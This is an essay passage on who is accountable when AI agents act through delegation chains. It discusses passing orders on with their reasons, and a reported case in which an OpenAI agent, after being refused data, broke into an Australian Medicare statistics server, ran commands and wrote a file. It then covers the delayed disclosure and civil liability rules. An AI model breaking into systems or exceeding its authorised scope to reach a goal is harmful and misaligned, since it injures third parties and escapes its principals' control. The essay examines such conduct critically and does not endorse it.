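Accountability is harder to transfer than authority. Ana's first agent can give the third agent access to the delivery records. But if the sceptics about machine trust are right that software can't be answerable to anyone, no agent in the chain can take over accountability for what happens to those records. A person or a company has to remain accountable at every step.

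In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) argues that orders should be passed on with their reasons. Lumbroso calls language "cybernetic" when it brings about an action and "epistemic" when it conveys an understanding that the hearer can check. A delegate that receives only an order can't tell which departures from the order would serve its purpose and which would defeat that purpose. If Ana had explained that the firm wants to pay only for what arrived, and each agent had passed this on, the third agent could have recognised that changing the delivery records would defeat the purpose.

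Errors can also build up unnoticed along a chain, as they do over a month of invoices. If each step has an independent 0.98 chance of preserving what Ana meant, the chance that her meaning survives four steps is about 0.92. This is below the 0.9375 she needs even for ordinary invoices, and it doesn't include mistakes in the work itself. A stated reason helps because anyone along the chain can compare the latest order with it.

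Each agent should also give its reasons to whoever delegated the task to it. A report that the software "verified the new account" may be only a sentence that people tend to approve. Lumbroso wants a record of every consequential choice to include the condition that would have reversed it. For example, the software might record that it accepted the account because the supplier had confirmed it by phone, and that it would otherwise have held the payment. Ana can check this by ringing the supplier, and by giving the software a similar letter without a confirmation to see whether it holds the payment.

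The support for this proposal is mostly argument. Lumbroso describes three of his own projects with AI systems, but says they are illustrations, with no comparison to show what bare orders would have achieved. Explaining only the goal is also risky. An agent that knows how badly Ana needs a missing order has more reason to look in Ben's messages, so it also needs to know the reason for the limit, which is that the messages belong to Ben.

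### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and text messages. The agent then turned to a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the site's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

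OpenAI could not have authorised what the agent did, because the files belonged to the Australian government. Making the agent more reliable at finding data would not have solved the problem, since it broke in while looking for the data it had been sent to find.

OpenAI had made the agent, deployed it and set it to work, so it was easier to say who should answer for what the agent did than in Ana's office. But Nickel's and Fossa's accounts explain little of what OpenAI owed the Australians, who had given the agent no discretion and were not trusting anyone through it. The Australians could complain because people have a duty not to break into one another's computers, whether or not anyone has trusted them.

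OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It told the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email the next day and took the website offline on 15 September.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company's response was "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he explained that staff had seen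 the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts.

Kwon's admission about the email makes the delay harder to excuse. When only the delegator knows what its agent has done, the injured party can't ask for an explanation or protect itself until the delegator tells it. OpenAI now says it will notify those affected even before it fully understands an incident.

People chose to delay, and it is easier to blame them for that than for the break-in, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended. But a lack of intention is only a partial excuse. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026), Jack Nelson, a security officer and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, draws a comparison with a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone, but he knew that it could. The comparison gets stronger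 with each incident, and OpenAI has since shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it didn't stay within its authorised scope well enough.

Criminal law may not reach such cases. Some of the legal experts in the Los Angeles Times article think prosecutors would face an extremely high burden, because there is no evidence that the companies designed their models to break into other networks. Civil courts, by contrast, decide who should bear the loss. *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, describes a California statute, AB 316, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or share the fault with others.

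Those defences would matter if Ana's software broke into a supplier's server while looking for a missing order. One company trained the model, the vendor connected it to the internet, and Ana gave it the task. Under a rule like California's, none of them could blame the software, but each could still blame the other two. The supplier agreed to none of this and shouldn't have to work out which of the three to pursue. Before Ana hands over the task, she and the vendor could agree in writing which of them will tell an injured supplier what happened and pay for the damage first. They could divide the cost between them afterwards.
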